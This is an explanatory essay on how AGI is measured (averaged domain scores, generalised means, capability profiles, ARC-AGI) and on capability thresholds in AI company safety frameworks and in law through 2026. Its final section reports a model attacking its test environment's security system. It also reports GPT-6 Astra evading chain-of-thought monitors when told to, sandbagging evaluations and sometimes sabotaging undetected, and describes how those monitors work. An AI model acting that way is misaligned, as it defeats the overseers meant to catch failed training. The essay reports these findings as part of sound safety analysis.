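The total is an ordinary average, so strength in some domains can make up for a missing ability in another. A system that scores 90% in nine domains and 0% in memory storage gets the same 81% total as one that scores 81% in all ten. Only the second could learn a new job, because the first would not retain what it learned from one day to the next. *A Definition of AGI* gives a similar example and recommends publishing the ten separate scores as well as the total.

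Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes changing the average instead. The generalized mean is a family of averages with an adjustable setting, *p*:

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here *s₁* to *s_n* are the scores in the *n* domains, each between 0 and 1, and *p* determines how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. Take two domains with scores of 0.9 and 0.1:

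- At *p* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary arithmetic mean, 0.5.
- As *p* approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, for which one multiplies the *n* scores and takes the *n*th root. Here that is 0.3.
- At *p* = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, 0.18.
- As *p* falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score, 0.1.

If nine domains score 90 and one scores 0, the arithmetic mean is 81, but the geometric mean is 0 because it is calculated from the product of the scores.

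Fourati doesn't pick a single value of *p*. The coherence-based score is the average of M_p over all values from −1 to 1, or equivalently half the area under the curve of M_p between those points. Fourati applied it to the early version of the domain scores, with these results:

| | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −0.5 | *p* = −1 | Coherence-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
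| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

GPT-5 scored 0 for memory storage, which would make its geometric mean 0. To avoid this, Fourati replaces every zero with one in a million, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. The results depend heavily on the replacement value. If it were 1%, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 39% and its coherence-based score would rise from 24% to about 36%. No test of memory storage is precise enough to distinguish a millionth of human ability from a hundredth.

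The score also rises abruptly when the weakest domain improves. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. Its arithmetic mean would rise from 58% to 61%, while its coherence-based score, by the same formula, would jump from 24% to about 55%. Gaining a memory might really make that much difference, but a forecast extrapolated from the 24% would have been far too low.

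As evidence for the new measure, Fourati points out that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to the 10–18% that versions of the model scored on ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle benchmark. GPT-4's 7% is similarly close to its 6% on another hard reasoning test. I would give this comparison little weight because it covers only two models and the scales have nothing in common. Slightly easier puzzles would have raised the ARC-AGI-2 result without changing GPT-5's memory.

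The choice of average doesn't affect whether a system counts as AGI, because every version of the formula gives 100% if all ten scores are 100 and less if any score is lower. It affects only how systems that fall short are scored, so it becomes important when someone sets a threshold below 100%. For example, a rule that took effect at 80% would cover the system with no memory if it used the arithmetic mean, but not if it used the geometric mean.

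### Profiles instead of a total

Google DeepMind's newer framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem by not adding up the scores. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

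Evaluators first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty, using private questions that an independent party has checked. They then give the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions. Finally, they plot the percentage of people the system outperforms on each of the ten faculties to produce a profile of the system.

The new framework compares systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, whereas Levels of AGI, published by the same company in 2023, compared them with people who already had the skill in question. Beating half of the general sample at a specialised task is much easier than beating half of the specialists. However, the new framework tests for weaknesses in all ten faculties, while the old one required good performance only on most tasks. A "50th percentile" system in one framework therefore needn't be one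 in the other.

Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the people in the sample. That is true of each faculty separately. But most people are better at some things than others, so many people whom the system beats on nine faculties might still beat it on the tenth.

This framework also needs tests that don't exist yet. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the tests for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition, and thought existing benchmarks were too public to be reliable. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public competition to build the missing evaluations.

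### Human abilities as a template for machines

Both the percentage score and the profiles take their categories from research on people, and those categories may not suit machines. Factor analysis finds groups of abilities that vary together among humans. Someone with a large vocabulary tends to reason well too, so psychologists can learn something about a person's reasoning from a vocabulary test. A language model can acquire an enormous vocabulary from its training text, and its reasoning may be much better or worse than that of a person with the same vocabulary score. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that many human tests might not be valid for computers, and Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some aspects of human cognition are irrelevant to AI. Machines also have abilities with no human counterpart, such as taking in text without seeing or hearing it.

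*A Definition of AGI* replies that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. This is a good reason to use the ten domains as a checklist. If the aim is to match an educated adult, a machine must be able to remember yesterday's conversation, whether or not memory is a separate factor in machines. It is a weaker reason to infer untested abilities from the score, the kind of inference that makes short intelligence tests useful for people.

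The weights are also open to challenge. Giving each domain 10% is simple, but CHC theory doesn't require it. If knowledge, literacy and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven domains shared the remaining 40%, GPT-5 would score 74%. If those three counted for 5% each, it would score a little under 49%. Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge that other weightings would be reasonable and say they chose equal weights to emphasise breadth. Aguilera Briones points out that psychologists developed CHC theory with no stake in any verdict about AI, but that someone had to choose the weights, adapt the tests and decide who certifies the result, and that those choices need to be disclosed.

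The hardest objection is that tools can make up for missing abilities. People who use GPT-5 for long projects can paste their notes into each conversation, and a model that gets facts wrong can look them up. *A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions" and doesn't accept them as substitutes for the ability itself. An employer might reasonably disagree, since people rely on notes at work too, and if an assistant always has the right information, it hardly matters whether it remembered or looked it up.

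According to the paper, the workaround eventually breaks down because rereading everything is slow and expensive, and it fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. Evaluators can test this, for instance by giving a system with its notes a month-long job and checking whether it still follows instructions from the first week. If it does, the zero for memory storage is weak evidence about its usefulness.

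Burnell and colleagues prefer to evaluate the whole system with its built-in tools, since outsiders often can't separate the model from the rest. They admit that tools can defeat the purpose of a test. For example, a system that searches the internet for the date of a battle hasn't shown that it remembers the date. At a minimum, they say, the people in the comparison group should have the same tools. The harness, or the software around the model, can also make a large difference to scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with one harness and 99.9% with another.

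### ARC-AGI: learning instead of knowing

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019, argued that intelligence lies in how efficiently a person or system learns skills, because a developer can produce almost any particular skill with enough training. For example, if one person passes a driving test after 20 lessons and another after 200, they have the same skill, but the first learned it more efficiently. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the series, defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

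Each of the original puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A simple rule might be to fill in every hollow shape. The puzzles need no language and no knowledge of the world beyond basics such as counting and recognising objects, so a model gets little help from its training text. ARC Prize takes its headline scores from unpublished puzzles to limit training on the answers.

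ARC-AGI is much narrower than the CHC score. *A Definition of AGI* places puzzles like ARC-AGI's within on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 lost three points. Even if perfect ARC-AGI results had earned all three, GPT-5's total would have risen only from 57% to 60%.

| Version | Launched | Format | Earlier scores | Best score for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Grid puzzles | 65.7% for GPT-5 in 2025 | 98.5% |
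| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Harder grid puzzles | 0% for language models without a reasoning stage, single digits for those with one | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Games without instructions | 0.26% for leading models | 100% |

The second version of ARC-AGI kept the grids but, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), added tasks that better distinguish between systems at higher levels of reasoning. ARC Prize (2025) chose puzzles that were still easy for people. AI systems made serious progress within nine months. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* reported a score of 9.9% for GPT-5, and by December 2025 ARC Prize had verified 37.6% for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 54% for a system that another company had built around a Google model.

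The third version, which ARC Prize (2026) launched on March 25, 2026, replaced the grids with small games. Players get no instructions, so they have to explore, work out what counts as winning and plan how to win. The score depends on whether a player finishes and how many actions it takes. If people typically complete a level in 40 actions, a system that takes 400 has learned less from each attempt than one that takes 45. Early models did very badly. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. It also describes a common failure, in which a model understood the immediate effect of an action but misunderstood the game as a whole.

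ARC Prize often says that humans score 100%. For the second version, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten people attempted each puzzle and at least two solved it. This shows that every puzzle can be solved by some ordinary people, but it doesn't show that an ordinary person can solve all of them. For the third version, the human standard is the median number of actions among people who completed a level, which excludes those who gave up.

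The three versions of ARC-AGI seem to measure different things. ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026 lists the model Inkling 2 Small at 96.5% on the first version, 81.7% on the second and 2.55% on the third. Anyone who treated the grid puzzles in the first two versions as a general test of learning would have expected the model to do far better at the games in the third.

When ARC Prize launched the third version of its benchmark, it said that a full score wouldn't prove AGI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Replacing a benchmark each time machines master it can look like the AI effect that followed Deep Blue's victory at chess, but these statements give ARC Prize a better defence than most. The foundation is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI that improves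 itself.

The speed of the change is a bigger problem for forecasting and safety commitments. In May 2026, GPT-5.5's score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.43%, so a rule that took effect at 50% would have seemed unlikely to apply soon. By September, a model had scored above 50% in both of ARC Prize's main harnesses.

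## Capability thresholds in company safety frameworks and in law, 2023 to 2025

In the first safety frameworks, developers promised safeguards for specific dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. They didn't tie these promises to AGI or to a score for general ability.

### Why the triggers are specific

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) explains most fully the choice to set thresholds for separate categories of capability. Abilities in different fields improve at different rates, so OpenAI wanted its precautions to start when any one of them became dangerous. A system could be far from AGI by most definitions and already be able to guide someone competently through growing a virus. Separate categories also let biologists write the biology tests and let the company restrict one use of a model without withholding the others.

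Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, has a similar design. The company looked for the main ways a model could cause a disaster, then for the smallest set of abilities each would require. AGI is a poor threshold under this approach because most disasters would require much less capability.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) added five criteria for the risks it tracks. Each risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. AGI is not in itself a harm, and it does not meet the measurability criterion until people agree on a test.

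A list covers only the dangers somebody has thought of, and OpenAI admitted in 2023 that its own list was almost certainly incomplete. A trigger based on AGI would at least cover dangers nobody had listed. The coding start-up Magic kept the term in its "AGI Readiness Policy", which METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes in its list of published frameworks.

### The if-then form

The promises in these frameworks are conditional: if a model can do a certain thing, then certain protections will be in place. A complete promise has four parts, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) illustrates for weapons:

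1. A threshold. The model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
2. An evaluation that gives warning. Anthropic compares what such people could achieve with the model and with the online resources of 2023.
3. A required safeguard. The model must resist persistent attempts at misuse, and its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) must be well protected against criminals and other non-state thieves.
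4. A promise for the case where the safeguard isn't ready. Anthropic will use stopgaps that give the same assurance, or else withdraw the model.

The warning has to come early because a model keeps improving between tests. Anthropic (2023) planned to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better methods as well as more computing. A model trained with twice the computing, by methods twice as efficient, has four times the effective compute. The company aimed to design its tests to trigger a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. A model that fell just short of the warning level at one test would then have at most two-thirds of the dangerous amount of effective compute at the next.

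Google DeepMind combined a sixfold buffer with a sixfold interval between tests. In the worst case, its model would reach the danger level just as the next test began. Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's schemes also both assumed that the company knew how far its model was from the danger level. Anthropic dropped its fixed buffer in October 2024 because the science couldn't yet support a precise figure.

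### Three original designs

Anthropic published its policy in September 2023 and modelled it loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) requires stricter measures than the one before. The company defined only ASL-2, for its models at the time, and ASL-3, for the next step up in risk, and promised to define each further level before training models at the level below. It promised above all to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever it could not keep up with the required safety measures. It also agreed to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

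OpenAI followed with its own framework in December 2023. It graded risks in cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy from "low" to "critical", before and after safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if every risk was "medium" or below after safeguards, and could develop it further only if every risk was "high" or below.

Google DeepMind called its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and listed seven of them. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the framework is only six pages long. The framework's fallback was looser than the others. If a model set off the warning tests before safeguards were ready, the company would put work on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. Anthropic's policy also allowed for new tests, which are reasonable if the first ones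 were crude, but it required the company to pause training and amend the policy before resuming.

All three companies included a threshold for AI that does AI research:

| Company | First version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An early guess at ASL-4: a model whose weights would be "a massive boost to a malicious AI development program" | Lower: "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Higher: "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" |
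| OpenAI | Critical: "conduct AI research fully autonomously" | High: equivalent to giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". Critical: "recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)" |
| Google DeepMind | Level 1: "significantly accelerate AI research at a cutting-edge lab". Level 2: "fully automate the AI R&D pipeline" | Acceleration: AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Automation: do the work of "any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI capabilities" |

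These thresholds are the nearest thing in the frameworks to an AGI trigger. Like Nilsson's employment test, they compare a machine with people doing paid work, but only for one job. A system could cross all of them and still fail the coffee test. The thresholds also partly cover dangers that the frameworks don't list. In 2023 OpenAI said it feared an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself and each improvement speeds up the next. Such a process could quickly produce dangerous abilities that the company had not listed.

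### Who decides, and who can change the rules

| Company | Who decides that a threshold is met | Who may amend the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In the 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff who oversees the policy | The board of directors, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body |
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group; the board may reverse the decision | The same people by the same process |
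| Google DeepMind | Nobody named in 2024; from February 2025, internal councils approve the response to a warning | Nobody named in 2024; from September 2025, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review updates |

Each company judges its own model. OpenAI's leaders appoint the advisory group and can act without it. Google DeepMind (2025) lists three councils that might approve a response plan, but doesn't specify which makes the final decision. Anthropic best separates the power to apply a threshold from the power to rewrite it, since the officials who apply it can't rewrite it without the board.

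Outsiders depend on what the companies publish. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to release summaries of their test results, and Anthropic promised a yearly outside review of whether it had followed its procedures. The reviewer checks whether the company wrote the required report, but not whether the report's conclusion was right.

### The same acceleration under three policies

A doubling in the speed of AI progress in the spring of 2025 would have met Anthropic's higher threshold, which the company defined as two years of average progress in one year. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, so two years of progress is 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold increase. A model that crosses this threshold requires at least enough security to stop a hostile state from stealing it.

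Google DeepMind gave a doubling of the pace of AI progress as an example of the lower of its two levels, which called for the third of five security levels. The same doubling would fall well short of OpenAI's Critical threshold, which requires producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A model could also reach Critical by being a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which OpenAI does not define numerically. If a model reached Critical, OpenAI would halt further development until it had worked out what safeguards would be enough.

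A prediction that a company will "cross its AI research threshold" in a given year would thus refer to quite different events at the three companies. Google DeepMind's wording also changed. In 2024, its lower level covered a model that *could* accelerate research if widely used. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) covers one that "has been used" to do so, and no longer gives a figure for the acceleration. The newer wording relies on evidence instead of speculation, but the threshold is met only after the acceleration has begun.

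### One threshold from definition to safeguard

Anthropic's lower threshold in the May 2025 policy, fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher, looks fairly concrete because the company employs such people and knows what they do. But "fully" leaves open whether a system qualifies if it does 95% of the work and a colleague has to fix the rest. The job will also change as AI takes over parts of it, so a model that could replace a junior researcher of 2025 might not be able to replace one hired two years later.

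Anthropic first checks whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one it tested fully. A model meets this standard if it shows four times the effective compute on relevant tests or if six months of improvements in how people use the model have accumulated. Anthropic counts months because it has no good measure of those improvements. If neither condition holds, Anthropic doesn't have to test the model further, though the Responsible Scaling Officer can still order more tests.

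The next test is whether a model can do "a wide range of 2-8 hour software engineering tasks" without help, a checkpoint set well below the threshold. Falling short of it is enough to rule out both AI research thresholds. The policy doesn't specify how many kinds of task make a wide range, or how often the model must succeed. The success rate matters a great deal because, on METR's measure, a model's 80% time horizon can be a small fraction of its 50% one. A model could therefore be close to the checkpoint at a 50% success rate but far from it at 80%.

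Once a model reaches the checkpoint, Anthropic starts testing for the threshold itself. The company must show that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold, even with improvements that outsiders could plausibly make. The evidence includes an account of how the ability could lead to harm, test results, serious attempts to get the best performance out of the model, and an informal forecast of progress before the next round of testing. If the company can't make this case, it must act as though the model has crossed the threshold, so uncertainty leads to more protection.

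Anthropic's 2023 policy had a separate threshold for models that could copy themselves and acquire resources, defined as a 50% success rate on a published list of tasks. An outsider with access to the model could in principle have checked this by running the tasks. In October 2024, Anthropic turned the threshold into a checkpoint and replaced fixed tests with a reasoned case, which is harder to check. It argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Those are good reasons, given how quickly benchmarks become outdated. However, two honest readers of the same case can disagree, and the decision rests with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

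If they find the threshold is met, two safeguards apply. One is the ASL-3 Security Standard, which is meant to stop criminals, corporate spies and most insiders from stealing the model's weights. Anthropic expected this standard to occupy 5–10% of its staff. The other is a written argument that the company has identified the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and reduced them to "acceptable levels", as judged by the same two people.

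When the required security isn't ready, Anthropic may approve a stopgap, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If no stopgap is good enough, it will delete the weights. It also won't train models of equal or greater ability until the security is in place. These penalties are severe, but Anthropic expected to need them rarely, and because it chooses its own stopgaps, it has a strong incentive to find one.

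OpenAI says it bases its decisions on "holistic judgment" as well as scores, and Google DeepMind expects "some level of subjective analysis". Vague thresholds leave more room for judgment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that the framework's biological threshold doesn't specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices to make a weapon or all of them.

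A model's ability to do AI research is particularly hard for outsiders to judge. An independent biologist can test a model's advice on viruses, but the best evidence that AI is speeding up a company's research is the company's own rate of progress. Google DeepMind plans to use such internal evidence, since it doesn't expect any outside group to put much more effort into AI research than it does. This is sensible, but it leaves developers with most of the evidence about the threshold closest to AGI.

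### The Seoul commitments

At a summit of governments and companies in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers signed the agreement set out in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories included OpenAI, xAI, Samsung Electronics, Naver and China's Zhipu.ai, and more organisations had joined by February 2025.

Each company that hadn't already published a safety framework agreed to do so before the next summit, in France in early 2025. According to the UK government, the frameworks were to explain how the company would measure the risks of its most advanced models, when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless mitigated, and how it would stay below that point. In extreme cases, the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". This promise was firmer than the one in OpenAI's Charter about a rival's project, because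 it concerned each company's own models and didn't depend on a forecast.

The commitments were voluntary. Each company set its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", so one developer could accept a risk that another considered intolerable. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* reports that countries aimed to develop proposals on severe risks with companies, researchers and civil society before the French summit.

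Publication was the part that outsiders could check, and companies largely followed through. By March 2025, METR's list included frameworks from at least 11 companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Once a threshold is public, a company that ignores it risks embarrassment, which is the first of CSET's four ways to make a promise credible. But the company can also rewrite the threshold, as Anthropic did with its whole policy when it released a third version in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

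### Computing power as a legal trigger

Lawmakers needed a trigger that didn't depend on a developer's judgment of its own model. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, both rely on the amount of computing used in training, so neither has to define AGI.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
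| Legal effect | The law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk | The model is a "frontier model"; the heaviest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Main duties | Evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, report critical safety incidents |
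| Who can change the number | The European Commission | The state legislature |

An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. A common rule of thumb for estimating the total used in training is to multiply the number of a model's parameters (its adjustable weights) by the number of word fragments in its training data, then by six. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

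Under the European Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is only presumed to meet the underlying test, which is whether it matches or exceeds the most advanced models in ability. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other evidence, such as its benchmark results or number of users.

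### Compute against capability

Compute is useful as a threshold because people can count it. A developer can estimate the total used in training before it starts, and an auditor can check that figure against records of chips, electricity and cloud bills. Developers can't test for a capability until they have a trained model. Even then, as OpenAI acknowledges, a test shows only the minimum a model can do, because somebody may later find a better way to use it.

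Compute is a weak proxy for danger, though, and it gets weaker each year. Anthropic roughly estimated that better training algorithms reduced the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 2.8 a year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train could be matched two years later with about 1.3 × 10²⁴, far below the European threshold. The threshold also covers a growing number of models that are no longer exceptional. Anthropic estimated that the computing used for the leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, which would take it from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations in about 19 months.

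Neither threshold includes the computing a model uses while answering questions, and since 2024 developers have greatly improved models by letting them reason for longer. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that advances in reasoning could give models new abilities with less training than before. A small model trained only on biological data might also be more dangerous than a much larger one that writes advertisements.

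Compute therefore works better for deciding which models need scrutiny than for deciding what to do about them. Anthropic used effective compute to decide when to test its models. SB 53 uses compute and revenue to determine which companies must publish a framework, and requires each framework to set out the capability thresholds that the company uses to identify catastrophic risks. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

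This makes a voluntary threshold legally enforceable while it is in effect. The company may still change the threshold if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

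## What companies did when thresholds were reached or rewritten, 2025 and 2026

### Precautions in 2025

The first thresholds that led Anthropic and OpenAI to add major safeguards concerned biological weapons, and neither company was sure its model had reached them.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its ASL-3 safeguards, which its policy required for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one company trial, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high with Opus 4 as with the internet alone. Anthropic did not take this as proof that the model had reached the threshold, but it could not rule that out, as it had been able to do for every earlier model. It added filters that block a narrow range of weapons-related answers, and more than 100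 security controls to protect the model's weights.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic changed the security standard it was about to apply so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company met the revised standard, but outsiders can't tell whether it would have met the earlier one.

In June 2025, as its models approached the "High" threshold for biology, OpenAI described the safeguards and tests it was preparing, as it later recounted in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In July it treated ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser for its user, as High in biology. OpenAI said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

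Both companies applied their thresholds cautiously, which suits a safety rule because a false alarm mostly meant unnecessary refusals for some biologists. But the dates are hard for forecasters to use, because they mark when the companies could no longer rule out danger with their tests, which may be well before the models became dangerous. A more precise test might have shown that Anthropic's model definitely needed the new safeguards, or that Anthropic could release it without them.

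### Rewriting the rules

Each company also made one large revision to its framework, OpenAI in April 2025 and Anthropic in February 2026.

| Subject | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: condition for release | Every risk "medium" or lower after safeguards | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| OpenAI: rivals | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
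| Anthropic: safeguards not ready | Pause training or delay release | The company decides, with a public roadmap and regular risk reports |
| Anthropic: rivals | A warning that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones | An appendix of commitments related to competitors |

OpenAI's clause on rivals allowed it to relax its safeguards only if it confirmed that the risks had changed, announced the adjustment, judged that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and kept its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

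One sensible argument for the clause is that if a rival has already released an equally dangerous model with no protection, a criminal will use that one, and OpenAI's caution will prevent very little harm. But the clause could also let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. For example, if two companies block 95% of dangerous requests and a third releases a model that blocks 50%, a clause like OpenAI's would let the first two both drop to 55% and still have stronger protections than the third. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether the clause's conditions were met. It did not cite the clause in its announcements about Astra in August and September 2026.

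Anthropic's revision went further. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the commitment to pause whenever safety measures fell behind, PC Gamer reported in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call it the policy's most significant update up to then.

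According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* (2026), Anthropic replaced that commitment with a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and could now continue development at its own discretion. It kept a narrower promise to delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Like the promise in OpenAI's Charter to help a rival, this one might not apply in a close race.

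The policy has kept the same basic structure since. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July 8, separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own roadmap. It also provides for outside review of the risk reports, which the company could otherwise write and assess alone.

Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. The concern about competition is understandable, because if Anthropic stops and nobody else does, less careful companies build the most capable models and Anthropic loses whatever influence it had over them. But this was foreseeable when Anthropic made the promise in 2023, since it already had several strong rivals, and a promise to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing hurts the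 company.

People who followed the policy closely disagreed about whether Anthropic had broken its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by an Anthropic employee, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. It also concedes that it was easy to get the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A critic who replied to the post on LessWrong reported that, on more than a dozen occasions, Anthropic employees had presented the policy as an explicit commitment to which outsiders should hold the company. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many informed outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded that no laboratory's safety promises were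 worth anything.

The defence is right about the text, but the critics have the stronger argument about what people could reasonably rely on. Anthropic dropped the commitment even though doing so brought bad headlines and lost trust, so outsiders should expect less from the next such promise, whichever company makes it.

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. That would have come close to the higher AI research threshold in Anthropic's 2025 policy, and may have met it, depending on the baseline. Meeting the threshold would have required Anthropic to show that its security could stop a hostile state, or that it had an equally good stopgap, whereas under the revised policy Anthropic decides for itself how to respond.

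### GPT-6 Astra reaches "Critical"

OpenAI first treated a released model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and six months later it had a model that might belong in the top category.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-day flaws (those unknown to the software's makers) "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. A model at this level needs safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI hadn't decided in advance what those safeguards would be, and was to halt further development until it had.

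On August 7, after a few days of tests on Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused all internal work on the model that didn't meet its new security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on August 18 that some training and evaluation of Astra met the requirements, but a significant number of other jobs were still paused.

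OpenAI gave its firm verdict on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this version than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it took control of a computer through a hardened browser and combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user full control.

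These results are impressive but cover only a few targets. The definition refers to "many" systems, so the rating depends partly on a judgment by OpenAI's leaders that Astra could do the same on others. That judgment was cautious and somewhat against the company's interests, which makes the rating easier to believe than a claim that the model was safe.

OpenAI planned for two dangers: criminals using the model, and the model attacking something on its own. It trained Astra to refuse criminals' requests more reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for Sol. Refusals alone would not stop a persistent attacker, who would still have a 59% chance of at least one success in ten attempts if the attempts were independent. OpenAI also uses separate filters and watches for suspicious accounts, and it initially limited advanced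 cyber work to a small group of testers.

OpenAI relied on better training and monitoring to address the second danger. In one test, it gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security system instead. Sol did so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Automated monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, and can stop the model. During development, staff had 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the work if they couldn't. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

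On the day it released Astra, OpenAI disclosed a weakness in the monitors. Its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and could sometimes commit sabotage undetected. In OpenAI's alignment tests overall, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. But the monitors are meant for cases where training has failed, and they add little protection in those cases if they work only while the model isn't trying to defeat them.

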